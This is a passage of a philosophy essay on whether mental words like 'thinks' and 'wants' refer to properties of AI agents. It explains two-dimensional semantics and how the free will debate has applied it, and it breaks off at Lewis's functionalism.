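# Can "belief" and "desire" refer to properties of AI systems?

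## How does a word come to pick out a property, and what does two-dimensional semantics add?

People often describe AI systems with the words they use for one another's minds. After an AI agent rebooks a journey, a user might say, "it thinks the 9:40 train is cancelled and wants to get you there on time." A listener would know what to expect of the agent. It is harder to say whether "thinks" and "wants" pick out real properties of the system. That depends partly on what happens inside the system and partly on how these words work.

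Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour by beliefs, desires and intentions. To believe something is to take it to be the case, and to desire something is to want it to be the case. Beliefs and desires explain action together. For example, a traveller looks for another train because she wants to arrive by noon and believes that the 9:40 is cancelled, and the explanation needs both states. An ascription is a statement that a person, animal or system has such a mental state.

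A language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict text. It takes in a stretch of writing and returns a probability for each possible next piece. Developers usually train it further to act as an assistant. An AI agent is a language model joined to memory, tools and a loop that lets it act over many steps. In the train case, a surrounding program queries a timetable service, adds the reply (which contains the word "cancelled") to the model's input and runs the model again. The model then produces a command to book the 9:10, and the program carries it out. Even if this description is correct, it leaves open whether anything it describes amounts to a belief.

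The user's sentence raises three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether "thinks" and "wants" pick out anything in the agent. This is a question about reference, the relation between a word and the thing or property in the world that it picks out. The second is about truth, whether this agent thinks that this train is cancelled. The third is about usefulness, whether talking this way helps people to predict the agent or to correct it when it goes wrong.

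The answers to these questions can differ. Suppose that the agent has beliefs in the fullest sense, but the user has misread its log, and the train it has ruled out is the 9:14. Then "thinks" picks out something in the agent, but the ascription is false. Or suppose that the agent has no beliefs. The ascription may still be useful, just as navigators steer well by imagining a sphere of stars that turns around the earth, though there is no such sphere. Most users' evidence is that mental words help them predict an agent's behaviour, and this does not by itself establish that the words refer or that the ascriptions are true. A theory of belief might tie truth to predictive success, but that tie would need an argument.

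In the user's sentence, "thinks" and "wants" are a human speaker's words. What they refer to is a separate question from whether the agent's own words refer to a train when it writes "the 9:40 is cancelled".

### Description and causal history

On an old account of reference, a word picks out whatever fits a description in speakers' minds. Knowing the meaning of "bachelor" would then be grasping a criterion that settles who counts as a bachelor in any possible situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* finds versions of this idea in Plato, Locke, Hume, Frege and Carnap, among many others. It notes that speakers who mean the same thing by a word share a criterion, which also determines what the word applies to. If "belief" works like this, it seems we could find out whether an AI system has beliefs by stating the criterion and checking whether the system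 meets it.

Proper names are a problem for the account. Most people who have heard of the logician Kurt Gödel know only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. The philosopher Saul Kripke imagined that a man called Schmidt had done the proof and that Gödel stole it. The description "the man who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic" would then fit Schmidt, but people who say "Gödel" would still be talking about Gödel and would be wrong about what he did. The rival account explains reference by causal history. Speakers acquired the name from other speakers, who acquired it from others, in a chain that leads back to Gödel himself, and nobody along the chain needs a correct description of him.

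Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment extends the point from names to kinds of stuff. Putnam imagines a distant planet much like ours, where a colourless, odourless, drinkable liquid fills the rivers and falls as rain. The inhabitants call it "water", but its molecular structure is not H₂O but a different one, which Putnam abbreviates as XYZ. Oscar on Earth and his counterpart Twoscar on Twin Earth are exactly alike on the inside, yet Oscar's word "water" refers to H₂O and Twoscar's refers to XYZ, so nothing in their heads accounts for the difference. Externalism is the general view that what a word means depends partly on the speaker's surroundings.

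Kripke's notion of a rigid designator explains why this affects meaning and not only reference. A possible world is a complete way that things could have been, and a rigid designator picks out the same thing in every one of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* illustrates this with two chess players, Anand and Gelfand. The name "Anand" is rigid, so if Gelfand says "Anand could have become a professional tennis player", his remark is true only if Anand himself becomes one in some possible world. The description "the 15th world chess champion" is not rigid, because it picks out Anand in the actual world but Gelfand in a world where Gelfand won the 2007 championship tournament.

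Kripke and Putnam held that words for natural kinds, like names, pick out the same thing in every possible world. "Water" picks out H₂O even in worlds where some other liquid fills the lakes. "Water is H₂O" is therefore true in all possible worlds, which makes it necessary. But no one could have known it just by thinking about the word "water", and chemists had to discover it.

If "belief" works like "water", people may have used it competently for thousands of years without knowing which property it picks out, and they couldn't work out whether an AI agent has beliefs just by reflecting on the word. They would first have to learn something about the human cases that gave the word its reference.

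### From one intension to two

Two-dimensional semantics tries to keep what was right in the old account while accepting Kripke's and Putnam's cases. It starts from two standard notions, extension and intension. An expression's extension is what it applies to in a world. A name's extension is its bearer, a general term's is the class of things that fall under it, and a sentence's is its truth-value. An expression's intension is a function that takes a world and returns the expression's extension there.

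Intensions capture differences that extensions miss. In *Two-Dimensional Semantics*, David Chalmers illustrates this with two terms from W. V. Quine, "cordate" for a creature with a heart and "renate" for a creature with a kidney. In the actual world the same animals are cordates and renates, so the terms have the same extension. Their intensions differ because in some possible worlds there are creatures with hearts but no kidneys. Rudolf Carnap suggested in 1947 that intensions might also capture what Gottlob Frege had called sense, the aspect of meaning that shows up in reasoning. Frege's example was two old names for Venus, "Hesperus" for the evening star and "Phosphorus" for the morning star. "Hesperus is Hesperus" is trivial, but "Hesperus is Phosphorus" was a discovery. If the two names had different intensions, that would explain the contrast.

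If Kripke is right, "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" have the same intension. Both names are rigid, meaning that they pick out Venus in every world where Venus exists. So something other than the ordinary intension has to account for the discovery that Hesperus is Phosphorus.

Two-dimensionalists reply that reference depends on the world in two ways. Chalmers asks the reader to imagine a world in which the bright object in the evening sky is a satellite of the Earth and Venus is visible only in the morning. We can consider this world as counterfactual, that is, as a way things might have gone but did not. Since Hesperus is in fact Venus, we should then say that Hesperus would not have been visible in the evening. We can also consider the same world as actual, that is, as a hypothesis about how things really are. We should then say that Hesperus has turned out to be a satellite of the Earth.

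Each role gives a word its own intension. The primary intension is what the word picks out in each way the world might turn out, when that way is taken as actual. The secondary intension is what the word picks out in other possible worlds, once the facts of the actual world have fixed its reference. Kripke's arguments concern the secondary intension, and two-dimensional semantics adds the primary one.

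Chalmers (1995), in *The Components of Content (1995 version)*, puts this formally. Let $W$ be the set of possible worlds and $W^*$ the set of centred worlds, which are worlds with one individual and one time marked as "here". The marking is necessary because a single universe might contain both Earth and Twin Earth, and "water" has no definite reference in it until one says which planet the speaker lives on. Now let $F(v, w)$ be what the word picks out in world $w$ if the centred world $v$ turns out to be actual. Write $v'$ for $v$ with its marking removed, and $a$ for the speaker's real situation. Then

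$$f_1(v) = F(v, v') \qquad\qquad f_2(w) = F(a, w)$$

where $f_1$ is the primary and $f_2$ the secondary intension. The primary intension lets the actual world vary and looks at what the word picks out in that same world. The secondary intension holds the actual world fixed and travels to others. At the speaker's own world they must agree, since $f_1(a)$ and $f_2(a')$ are both $F(a, a')$.

### The matrix for "water"

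If we consider only two worlds, we can write out the whole function. "The watery stuff" is short for the clear, drinkable liquid in the rivers and lakes around the speaker, which is H₂O in one world and XYZ in the other. In the table below, the rows represent which world is actual, and the columns represent which world the speaker is describing.

| "water" | in the H₂O-world | in the XYZ-world |
|---|---|---|
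| if the H₂O-world is actual | H₂O | H₂O |
| if the XYZ-world is actual | XYZ | XYZ |

The primary intension of "water" is the diagonal from top left to bottom right, which gives H₂O if the H₂O-world is actual and XYZ if the XYZ-world is. Because we live in the H₂O-world, the secondary intension is the top row, where every entry is H₂O. The bottom row is the secondary intension "water" would have had if the XYZ-world had been actual.

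The top right cell is the confusing one, because its entry is "H₂O" even though the lakes of that world contain none. Speakers in our situation should say that the lakes of the XYZ-world hold a liquid very like water that is not water, as Putnam concluded about Twin Earth. The bottom right cell does not contradict this, because it shows what water would be if our own lakes had turned out to hold XYZ.

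Sentences also have matrices, which we get by comparing the entries for their parts. "H₂O" has the same entry in all four cells because it picks out a molecular structure directly. "The watery stuff" picks out whatever liquid fills the lakes of the world being described, whichever world is actual.

| | H₂O-world actual, describing H₂O-world | H₂O-world actual, describing XYZ-world | XYZ-world actual, describing H₂O-world | XYZ-world actual, describing XYZ-world |
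|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the watery stuff" | H₂O | XYZ | H₂O | XYZ |
| "water is H₂O" | true | true | false | false |
| "water is the watery stuff" | true | false | false | true |

In this layout the two left-hand columns give the secondary intension, and the two outer columns give the primary.

The line for "water is H₂O" resolves the oddity that Kripke left. Its secondary intension is true at both worlds, so the sentence is necessary: given how things are, there is no world in which water is anything else. Its primary intension is false at the XYZ-world, so nobody could have known that the sentence was true without experience. We learned from experiments which row we are in. A speaker who lived before chemistry could understand "water", and could even see that whatever water turned out to be, it would be that necessarily, but she could not tell whether she was in the top row or the bottom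 row.

"Water is the watery stuff" shows the reverse pattern. It is true along the diagonal, so a speaker can accept it without empirical investigation (roughly, since "the watery stuff" is a crude summary of how people identify water). But it is contingent, because some other liquid might have filled the lakes. Gareth Evans gave a purer example by stipulating that "Julius" names whoever invented the zip. Anyone who understands the stipulation knows that if anyone invented the zip, Julius did. This is also contingent, because someone other than Julius might have invented it.

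Generalising from these examples, Chalmers claims that a sentence is necessary if and only if its secondary intension is true at all worlds. He also claims that a sentence is a priori (knowable without evidence from experience) if and only if its primary intension is true at all worlds considered as actual. Few people dispute the claim about necessity, but critics have attacked the bolder claim about the a priori. Derek Ball, for example, argues in *Two-Dimensionalism and the Social Character of Meaning* that nothing would count as a priori for a thinker prepared to revise any belief on the evidence.

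### Filling in the diagonal

Two-dimensional semantics relies heavily on people's ability to say what a word would pick out under various hypotheses. Chalmers recommends asking what water would turn out to be if a given world turned out to be actual. Some answers come easily, but others take thought, as when the lakes hold both XYZ and H₂O, the liquid that falls as rain differs from the liquid we drink, or most apparent liquids consist of very fine sand. The answers to all such questions together make up the word's primary intension. A phrase like "the clear, drinkable liquid around here" only approximates it, and Chalmers doubts that any finite phrase could do better.

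The description of the hypothetical world must include everything that might matter, but it must not use the word at issue. Describing the lakes as containing water would already settle what "water" picks out there. Chalmers therefore asks for a neutral vocabulary, free of names and natural-kind words whose reference depends on hidden facts. Given a full enough description in these terms of the liquids' appearance, behavior, composition and relation to us, a rational person could conclude that water is H₂O, or that it is XYZ, without further experiments. For the train sentence, we would likewise describe the agent's inputs, internal computations, outputs and training history, without saying that it "believes that the 9:40 is cancelled", and then ask whether "thinks" picks out any of this.

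Two-dimensional semantics is compatible with both descriptive and causal accounts of reference. If a causal chain determines what a word refers to, then the word's reference depends on how the world turns out, and its primary intension will record that dependence. A reference-fixing description, which is the condition a property must meet for a word to pick it out, can also mention causes. Frank Jackson, the other main proponent of the general theory, allows that speakers might use "water" for the actual natural kind that has been the dominant cause of their community's past use of the word. The two accounts are therefore less opposed than they seemed in Gödel's case. The condition "the property that normally causes this appearance", which Chalmers has proposed for colour experience, is a description, and it uses a causal connection to pick out a property the speaker may know nothing about.

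### Versions of the theory

Philosophers have used the formal matrix in different ways. In Chalmers's version, which he calls epistemic, the worlds down the side are hypotheses that reflection alone cannot rule out, and each diagonal entry gives what a speaker ought rationally to conclude on that hypothesis. These worlds need not contain the word, or anyone speaking. For example, "I am not uttering anything now" is false whenever someone says it, but a person cannot rule out by reflection alone that she is silent, so Chalmers includes worlds in which the sentence is true.

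Jackson uses the same matrix for "water", but calls the diagonal the A-intension (for "actual") and the top row the C-intension (for "counterfactual"). He also has a different aim. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he wants to account for how people coordinate through language, as when one person asks for the salt and another passes the right white grains. He takes the A-intension to be a template that guides speakers' classifications and that they largely share by convention. Chalmers's primary intensions depend on idealised reasoning, and can vary between speakers and even between utterances. On Jackson's view, English speakers should attach nearly the same condition to "wants", so there should be a single question of whether an AI agent meets it. On Chalmers's view, the traveller and the engineer who built the agent could attach different conditions to the word, and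 might then both be right when one says that the agent wants something and the other denies it.

David Kaplan built an earlier theory for words like "I", "here" and "now". A word's character, in his terms, is a rule that takes a context of utterance and returns a content. For "I", it returns whoever is speaking. He thought that names and natural-kind words have a constant character, meaning that their content is the same in every context. On his theory, the matrix for "water" would therefore have H₂O in every cell, and would not help explain why chemists had to discover that water is H₂O.

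Robert Stalnaker asks what an utterance would have expressed in each world if people there had used the same words, however they used them. This explains what a listener can learn from "Hesperus is Phosphorus" when she does not know what one of the names refers to. But it breaks the link with the a priori. In a world where "1" refers to 3 and "2" refers to 7, the sentence "1 + 1 = 2" is false, so even arithmetic fails somewhere along Stalnaker's diagonal. He has since withdrawn an early suggestion that the diagonal tracks what is knowable a priori. Applied to "belief", his method would include worlds where English speakers use the word for cupboards, and we can't learn from those worlds which property we mean by it. To learn that, we need a diagonal that keeps the word's current meaning and varies only the facts, which Chalmers and Jackson both supply.

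### Is "believe" like "water" or like "doctor"?

Some words have the same primary and secondary intension. Chalmers suggests "doctor" and "circle" as likely examples. The conditions for being a doctor are the same whether we consider a world as actual or as counterfactual, so every row of the matrix is the same, as with "the watery stuff". Doctors have no hidden nature that science could discover and that the word could refer to. Chalmers calls such concepts descriptive.

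It is not obvious where "believe" belongs. In a note to his account of neutral vocabulary, Chalmers lists it with "friend", "philosopher", "action" and "square" among the high-level expressions that such a vocabulary may contain, which would put it with "doctor". He does not argue for the placement there, but it matters for AI. If "believe" is descriptive, then anything that meets the conditions has beliefs, however it is built inside, and discoveries about the human brain will not change what the conditions are (though they could still show that some creature fails to meet them). This does not show that an AI agent meets the conditions, but being built differently from us would not count against it unless the conditions themselves mentioned construction.

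If "believe" instead works like "water", then human cases fix what it refers to. Suppose that a particular kind of neural organisation underlies the human behaviour we explain by beliefs, and that "believe" refers to it. An agent that rebooked trains as well as any person but lacked that organisation would be to believers what XYZ is to water. It would have something very like a belief, but "thinks" in the user's sentence would not refer to it.

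The judgement that would separate these readings corresponds to the top right cell of the matrix. We hold the facts about human beings fixed, consider something that behaves as they do but has a different inner organisation, and ask whether it believes anything. This thing can be in the actual world, as XYZ was when Putnam placed Twin Earth in our own galaxy. XYZ was then as real as water and still was not water. AI agents likewise share the actual world with the people whose beliefs gave the word its use. Asking what we would say if human heads turned out to contain something unexpected would not separate the readings, because we would presumably go on calling people believers and both readings predict this. Similarly, water would still have been water if it had turned out to be XYZ.

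## How has the free will debate used this method?

Philosophers have already debated a question of this form about another everyday notion, free will. Their debate centers on determinism, the thesis that the state of the world at one time and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens afterwards. Compatibilists hold that people could act freely even if determinism were true, and incompatibilists deny this. Libertarians (unrelated to the political movement) are incompatibilists who think people do act freely and that determinism is therefore false.

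One motive for incompatibilism is what choosing feels like. A waiter offers a diner chocolate or vanilla ice cream, and while she hesitates, either flavour seems open to her. John Searle described this feeling as a sense that we could be doing something else with all other conditions the same. But if determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature allow only one flavour, and she would be experiencing the choice as open in a way that it isn't. Because people make choices so often, Deery and Nahmias (2023), in *The Experience of Free Agency*, warn that we may be under a systematic illusion for most of our waking lives.

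Many people without philosophical training describe choosing in much the same way. In *Phenomenal Abilities* (2013), Deery, Bedke and Nichols asked participants to choose between two options, such as two charities. Deery's *Is agentive experience compatible with determinism?* (2014) reports that over 91% said they felt free to choose either way. The experimenters then explained determinism, checked that participants understood it, and asked whether the feeling was consistent with it. Participants said it was not, whether the choice was real or imagined and whether or not it had moral weight.

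This evidence is limited. Participants in an earlier study by Nahmias and colleagues (2004) gave compatibilist descriptions. Also, people who have just had determinism explained to them may be reporting conclusions about their experience that they would not have drawn from the experience alone. Capes, in *Libertarianism and Agentive Experience*, quotes Tim Bayne, who doubts that any experience could represent determinism as false, any more than it could represent the date the Taj Mahal was completed.

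But suppose the reports are right. Deery illustrates the resulting problem with a person who wakes at night and considers switching on the light. She feels free to do it and free to lie still. Now suppose a drug has paralysed her without her knowledge, and she feels exactly the same. We want to say that her feeling is accurate on the ordinary night and mistaken on the drugged one. But if determinism makes the feeling an illusion on both nights, we can't distinguish them by accuracy. Deery's solution copies the one Chalmers gave to a similar problem about colour.

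### Chalmers on colour

In *Perception and the Fall from Eden* (2006), Chalmers treats the content of an experience as the condition under which it is accurate, and asks which condition matches how the experience feels. A ripe apple's redness looks like a simple quality spread over its surface, not an arrangement of molecules or a power to cause experiences. Chalmers calls this quality perfect redness. He thinks primitivism, the view that colour experiences attribute such qualities to objects, describes the look of colours better than any rival view. The experience would be completely accurate only if the apple were perfectly red. He uses "Eden" to mean a world where things have perfect colours.

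Chalmers also thinks that we don't live in Eden. Scientists can explain how we see the apple by how its surface reflects light and how that light affects the eye and brain. An extra simple quality on the apple would explain nothing further. This makes perfect redness unnecessary but doesn't rule it out, so he adds a stronger argument. He imagines two communities whose eyes or brains differ slightly, so that the same apple normally looks red in one and green in the other.

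If both experiences are accurate, the apple is perfectly red and perfectly green. We could tell the same story about any colour, so every object would have every perfect colour and no colour experience could be wrong. If only one community sees accurately, something must explain why. But perception works equally well in both communities, evolution would not favour either, and we would have little reason to think that ours was the accurate one. Chalmers concludes that neither experience is accurate in this sense, because nothing has perfect colours.

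If that were the only sense, every colour experience would be an illusion. But we ordinarily count our experience of a red wall as accurate, and count it as a mistake when a white wall looks red because, unknown to us, red light is shining on it. Chalmers captures this distinction with another condition of accuracy, that the object has whatever property normally causes experiences of this kind in the perceiver. For us that is probably some way of reflecting light, which the red wall has and the white wall lacks. In the other community a different property would meet the same condition, much as "water" would have referred to XYZ if XYZ had filled our lakes.

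The causal condition alone does not capture how colours look. Chalmers describes Jack and Jill, who have exactly similar experiences of green although different properties normally cause them. The causal condition implies that their experiences attribute different properties to things, yet in a plain sense things look the same to both. The look of a leaf also doesn't seem to be about causes or experiences. So Chalmers keeps both conditions. The experience's perfect content requires the object to have the perfect colour, while its imperfect content requires the object to have the property that normally causes such experiences.

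Chalmers calls the relation between the two contents matching. In Eden, perfect redness would normally cause experiences of red. A property in our world matches perfect redness if it plays that role well enough, and the imperfect content requires a matching property. The perfect content therefore determines the imperfect one. The label "imperfect" is slightly unfortunate, since Chalmers thinks that when people call an experience accurate, they ordinarily mean that its imperfect content is satisfied. He likewise takes "that apple is red" to be true, because colour words ordinarily pick out the matching properties.

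Chalmers does not require a very close match. A shadow on a white floor seems to alter the surface itself, but the best candidate in our world is only a relation, in which something stands between the floor and the light. He thinks this may be good enough. When he discusses grey, though, he mentions the possibility (without adopting it) that no property matches, because white things in shade and grey things in sunlight might both cause the same experience. The experience would then have a causal condition of accuracy that nothing meets, just as nothing meets the description "the present king of France".

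### From colour to the feeling of freedom

Libertarians have used the feeling of freedom as evidence for their view. Capes quotes a version of their argument that Deery set out in order to attack it. In slightly different words, it runs:

1. We may presume that our experience of freedom is accurate.
2. The experience has libertarian content: it presents us as able to do otherwise with the past and the laws of nature held fixed.
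3. If it has that content, it is accurate only if libertarianism is true.
4. So we may presume that libertarianism is true.

Deery (2015), in *The Fall From Eden*, grants the claim about libertarian content, at least for argument's sake. But he argues that the experience could be accurate even if libertarianism is false, because the experience may also have an imperfect content. Deery and Nahmias explain the parallel with colour as follows.

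| | Colour | Freedom |
|---|---|---|
| How things appear | a simple quality covers the surface | several options are open, with the past and the laws held fixed |
| A world where things are exactly so | Eden | an "Agentive Eden" |
| Why our world may not be like that | the science of vision and the two communities | determinism, if it is true |
| Imperfect content | the object has the property that normally causes the experience | the chooser has the property that ordinarily accompanies or causes the experience |
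| What might meet it | a way of reflecting light | capacities that people use in choosing |

Deery begins by conceding that choosing feels open in a way that would require indeterminism. The evidence for this is mixed, so Deery could have disputed it, but conceding it avoids having to tell people that they have misdescribed their own experience.

Deery then needs the claim that an experience of freedom, like one of colour, can have more than one condition of accuracy. Chalmers's inverted communities made this plausible for colour, because it seemed arbitrary to say that one community saw correctly and the other didn't. A similar case for freedom is harder to construct. We would have to imagine people in whom the same feeling normally accompanied something quite different, such as compulsion, and we probably wouldn't call their feelings accurate. The paralysis case supports Deery better, because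 we already sort feelings of freedom into accurate and mistaken ones without first finding out whether determinism is true.

The next premise specifies the imperfect content. The chooser must have either the relevant property that people ordinarily have when they feel free to decide among options, or the property that ordinarily causes that feeling. Deery and Nahmias offer these as alternatives, but a property could accompany the feeling without causing it. This difference is hard to notice with colour, because the apple's surface is there before anyone experiences it, but in a person making a choice, the feeling and its causes may be parts of a single process. As with colour, the property must also match, meaning that it plays, as well as anything can in our world, the role that libertarian freedom would play in an Agentive Eden.

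Finally, this condition doesn't require indeterminism, because whatever ordinarily causes the feeling of freedom could also cause it in a deterministic world. If all the premises hold, the diner's feeling that she could choose either flavour might be accurate by the ordinary standard even in a deterministic world, despite the feeling's libertarian content.

This argument gives compatibilists only limited support. It blocks an inference from the feeling of freedom to indeterminism, and it means that determinism need not make every such feeling an illusion. But it doesn't show that anyone is free. It also doesn't show that freedom is compatible with determinism, because the feeling might be accurate by one standard while the word "free" applies by another. Deery and Nahmias suggest that compatibilism could then be true even of the free will that grounds moral responsibility. That would take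 a further argument, because a person does not deserve blame merely for having whatever property normally causes a feeling. Horgan and Timmons (2022), in *Is Agentive Freedom a Secondary Quality?*, note that Deery never flatly endorsed the view in his earlier paper and that he rejects it in his 2021 book.

### When the wrong thing causes the feeling

Spinoza thought that people believe themselves free because they are conscious of their actions and ignorant of the causes. Derk Pereboom, whom Capes quotes, concludes that we would feel just as free if our decisions had determining causes and we knew too little about them. If this ignorance is what normally causes the feeling, then on the simplest reading of Deery's condition, a person's feeling of freedom would be accurate whenever she didn't know what was causing her choice. It would be accurate even if she were carrying out a hypnotist's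 suggestion without remembering the session, though hardly anyone would call her free in that case.

Matching might exclude this case. In an Agentive Eden, libertarian freedom would not only produce a feeling but also let the chooser's own deliberation settle what she does, and ignorance can't do that. But the more we include in the role, the less certain it is that anything in our world plays it. If causing the feeling is enough, the experience will almost always be accurate, but we will learn very little from its accuracy. If the role also includes control over action, accuracy would be worth having, but we would have to find out how people deliberate, and we might find that nothing matches.

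The case of the paralysed woman raises a related difficulty. She deliberates as she would on any other night, and the brain process that usually produces her feeling of freedom is presumably producing it now. If that process is the property her experience attributes to her, then her feeling is accurate, which is the verdict Deery set out to avoid. The white wall case doesn't have this problem, because the red light has replaced the usual cause. For the woman's feeling to count as inaccurate, as it should, the property would have to include the working connection between her decision and her hand. The phrase "normally causes" gives us no reason to include that connection, so the role again has to determine what the property includes.

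Deery has developed another account of the feeling, which offers a detailed candidate for its cause. As Deery and Nahmias describe it, the account starts from prospection, the mental simulation of possible futures. To decide what to do, a person works out what would follow from each option. She treats her choice as a variable that can take several values, and she leaves out whatever might be causing it. Scientists do something similar when they test whether one thing affects another. They set the first to different values, ignoring what normally fixes it, and watch the second. If someone then asks her to think of the same choice as part of a deterministic system, its value has to be fixed by the values of earlier variables, and the two models seem to clash. Jenann Ismael compares them to views of a building from nearby and from far away, which differ without contradicting each other.

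Deery uses this account to argue that the experience only seems libertarian. But if prospection normally causes the feeling, we can also ask whether prospection should be called freedom. We can accurately describe it as leaving out the causes of one's choice, which resembles Spinoza's ignorance, or as comparing options and acting on the comparison, which is close to what many compatibilists mean by free will. Because both descriptions fit, finding the cause of the feeling would not by itself settle whether we had found freedom.

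### Is imperfect accuracy enough?

Siegel (2013), in *Are There Edenic Grounds of Perceptual Intentionality?*, objects that Chalmers's two contents separate what people believe from how things most immediately seem to them. If someone sees a pomegranate and learns that her experience is accurate by ordinary standards, we would expect her to conclude that the fruit has the quality it seems to have. On Chalmers's account, she should conclude only that it has some property that matches this quality. Siegel doubts that people discount appearances so thoroughly, since they find appearances hard to ignore even when they know better. She cites patients who report that their hallucinated voices become easier to ignore when medication makes the voices quieter.

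The objection seems more serious for freedom than for colour. Few people have a view about whether apples have primitive colours, so it is hard to tell which standard they apply. But the participants in Deery, Bedke and Nichols's experiments judged that their feeling of freedom was inconsistent with determinism. If people ordinarily apply the imperfect standard, the participants should have seen no conflict. Deery could answer that hearing about determinism made them switch to the perfect standard, and that they would switch back when asked whether the paralysed woman could really have reached the light. The surveys he describes don't test for this switch.

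Capes thinks the libertarian argument fails for a simpler reason. Suppose the diner's experience is accurate and nothing determined her choice. She might have been free even if something had determined it. Her experience would show that some choices are undetermined, but libertarians also claim that freedom requires undetermined choices, and no experience could present a claim about what freedom requires. So a compatibilist can reject the argument without giving the experience a second content. This seems right, but the worry about illusion remains, because the experience still presents something false if it has libertarian content and determinism is true.

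On Terry Horgan's rival account, the experience of choosing has no libertarian content. He distinguishes paying attention to an experience from making a judgement about it. By paying attention, the diner can tell that her experience doesn't present her choice as caused by earlier states, but she can't tell that it presents her choice as uncaused by them. People can easily confuse the two. Horgan adds that merely raising the question of determinism raises the standard for calling an act free so high that no determined act can meet it. People then mistake this higher standard for part of their experience.

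Horgan and Timmons accept a two-level view of colour, on which experience presents qualities that nothing has, while colour judgements attribute different properties and are often true. They consider the extra content a drawback, since common sense does not recognise it, but accept it for colour. They think we experience the nature of colours directly, so we can't say that we've misread the experience. They deny that we experience the nature of freedom in the same way, and if they're right, the feeling of freedom needs only one content and determinism does not threaten it. Deery takes an intermediate position, explaining the experience in terms of prospection. He agrees with Horgan that it is compatible with determinism, but thinks that options feel more open than they otherwise would because prospection leaves out prior causes, which would explain why so many people misjudge the experience.

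### Robot cats and the word "free"

The parallel dispute about the word "free" began with a thought experiment by Putnam. He imagined discovering that all the cats that have ever existed were robots controlled by Martians. He thought we should then say that cats had turned out to be robots, not that cats had never existed. "Cat" refers to whatever kind of thing the familiar examples belong to, even if nearly everything people believe about that kind is false.

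Mark Heller applied this method to freedom in *The Mad Scientist Meets the Robot Cats* (1996). Incompatibilists often describe a scientist who secretly controls someone's decisions by manipulating her brain, while leaving her with the desires and reasoning that compatibilists require for freedom. She seems unfree, which seems to refute compatibilism. Heller replies that "free act" may be a natural-kind term like "cat". Given that real cats are animals, a robot that looks like a cat is not a cat, but this doesn't show that cats could not have turned out to be robots. Likewise, the victim's act may be unfree because it differs in kind from the acts we normally call free, and those acts may still turn out to have determining causes. We consider a case as counterfactual when we judge the victim, but as actual when we ask about our own acts.

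Russell Daw and Torin Alter criticised this proposal in *Free Acts and Robot Cats* (2001). We can test the analogy by imagining that the Martians control people instead of cats. Peter van Inwagen had already imagined Martians who put a device into every human brain at birth and use it to cause all our decisions. Many people would conclude that nobody had ever acted freely, and few would say that free action had turned out to be action under Martian control. If that verdict is right, "free" has a condition that all the familiar examples might fail to meet, whereas "cat" has no such condition.

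Deery defends a natural-kind view that is better placed to handle such cases. It relies on Richard Boyd's account, in which a kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because something keeps them together. Common descent does this for orangutans, for instance, though no single property in the cluster has to belong to every orangutan. Deery thinks that free actions form such a kind. The concept of free action starts from examples of the most sophisticated goal-directed behaviour that people typically show, often when others are deciding whether to hold them responsible, and it refers to the cluster of capacities behind those examples. In the PhilPeople abstract of *Free actions as a natural kind* (2021), he says that the default answer to whether we have free will is "yes".

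The default can fail. As Deery and Nahmias explain, people would not choose freely on this view if the capacities they use turned out not to form a relevant kind. It also matters how the Martians operate. If they bypass a person's reasoning, her usual capacities are not producing her action. If they work through her reasoning, it is less clear that she is unfree, and philosophers disagree about such cases anyway. The example is less of a problem for Deery's view than for a simple comparison with cats, but someone who thinks any outside control removes freedom will not accept his view.

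Shaun Nichols thinks that both sides are partly right, because terms of this kind are ambiguous in how they refer. He developed the idea with Ángel Pinillos and Ron Mallon in *Ambiguous Reference* (2016). In one of its experiments, participants read about the catoblepas, which medieval writers described as a bull-like creature with a head too heavy to lift and a gaze that killed. Nothing fits this description, but participants also read that it had grown out of encounters with wildebeest. They tended to reject the statement that catoblepas exist and to accept that catoblepas are wildebeest.

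Since wildebeest exist, these answers conflict if "catoblepas" refers in the same way in both statements. They are consistent if people understand the word by its description when asked whether the animal exists, and by its causal history when asked what it was. Nichols concludes that "free will exists" may be false in one conversation and true in another, even if everyone agrees that people have mistaken beliefs about free will. Applying this to "free will" takes an extra step, because the experiment used an unfamiliar animal name, whereas people have a lifetime's experience of seeming to have free will.

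Gregg Caruso bases his reply on that experience in *Free Will Eliminativism* (2015). He is an eliminativist, so he thinks we should conclude that there is no free will. Caruso argues that even if Nichols is right about terms in general, "free will" differs from other terms that come with false theories, because the feeling of free agency helps to fix what it refers to. If the feeling presents a libertarian freedom that nobody has, the term fails to refer. But given Deery's two contents, the feeling could help to fix reference through the property that normally causes it, rather than the one it seems to present. Caruso would need to show that the perfect content is what matters for reference.

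Mallon, Edouard Machery, Nichols and Stephen Stich raise a more general difficulty in *Against Arguments from Reference* (2009). Philosophers often adopt a theory of how a term refers and then infer from it whether something exists. On a descriptive theory, the term refers to nothing if the description is false enough, whereas on a causal theory the thing exists and people were wrong about it. But philosophers choose between these theories largely by consulting intuitions about cases such as Gödel and Schmidt, and Mallon and his colleagues had found in earlier work that these intuitions vary. American students gave Kripke's answer more often than students in Hong Kong did, and people also disagreed within each group. If intuitions decide which theory is correct, different theories may be correct for different people, and if they don't, the theories have lost most of their support. Someone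 might argue that an AI agent has beliefs because "belief" refers to whatever causes certain behaviour, or that it has none because "belief" refers to something in human brains. Both arguments face the same difficulty, because each depends on a premise about reference that can't be established by examining the agent.

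## What does it mean to say that "belief" and "desire" name causal profiles?

Chalmers and Deery each picked out an unknown property by a single effect, which was an experience of colour for Chalmers and a feeling of freedom for Deery. David Lewis held that a mental word such as "belief" picks out a state by something much richer, its causal profile. This profile includes what typically causes the state and what the state typically causes, including its effects on other mental states. For example, a belief that the 9:40 is cancelled typically comes from reading a notice or hearing an announcement. Together with a desire to arrive by noon, it typically leads a traveller to look for another train. If "belief" works this way, whether the booking agent believes anything depends on whether one of its states has the right profile.

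Philosophers call views of this type functionalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines it as the doctrine that a state belongs to a given mental type because of the role it plays in a system, and not because of its internal constitution. Lewis came to the idea while defending the claim that mental states are brain states. His argument, first published in 1966, was short:

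1. Mental state M is the occupant of causal role R (by the definition of M).
2. Neural state N is the occupant of causal role R (by physiology).
3. So M is N.

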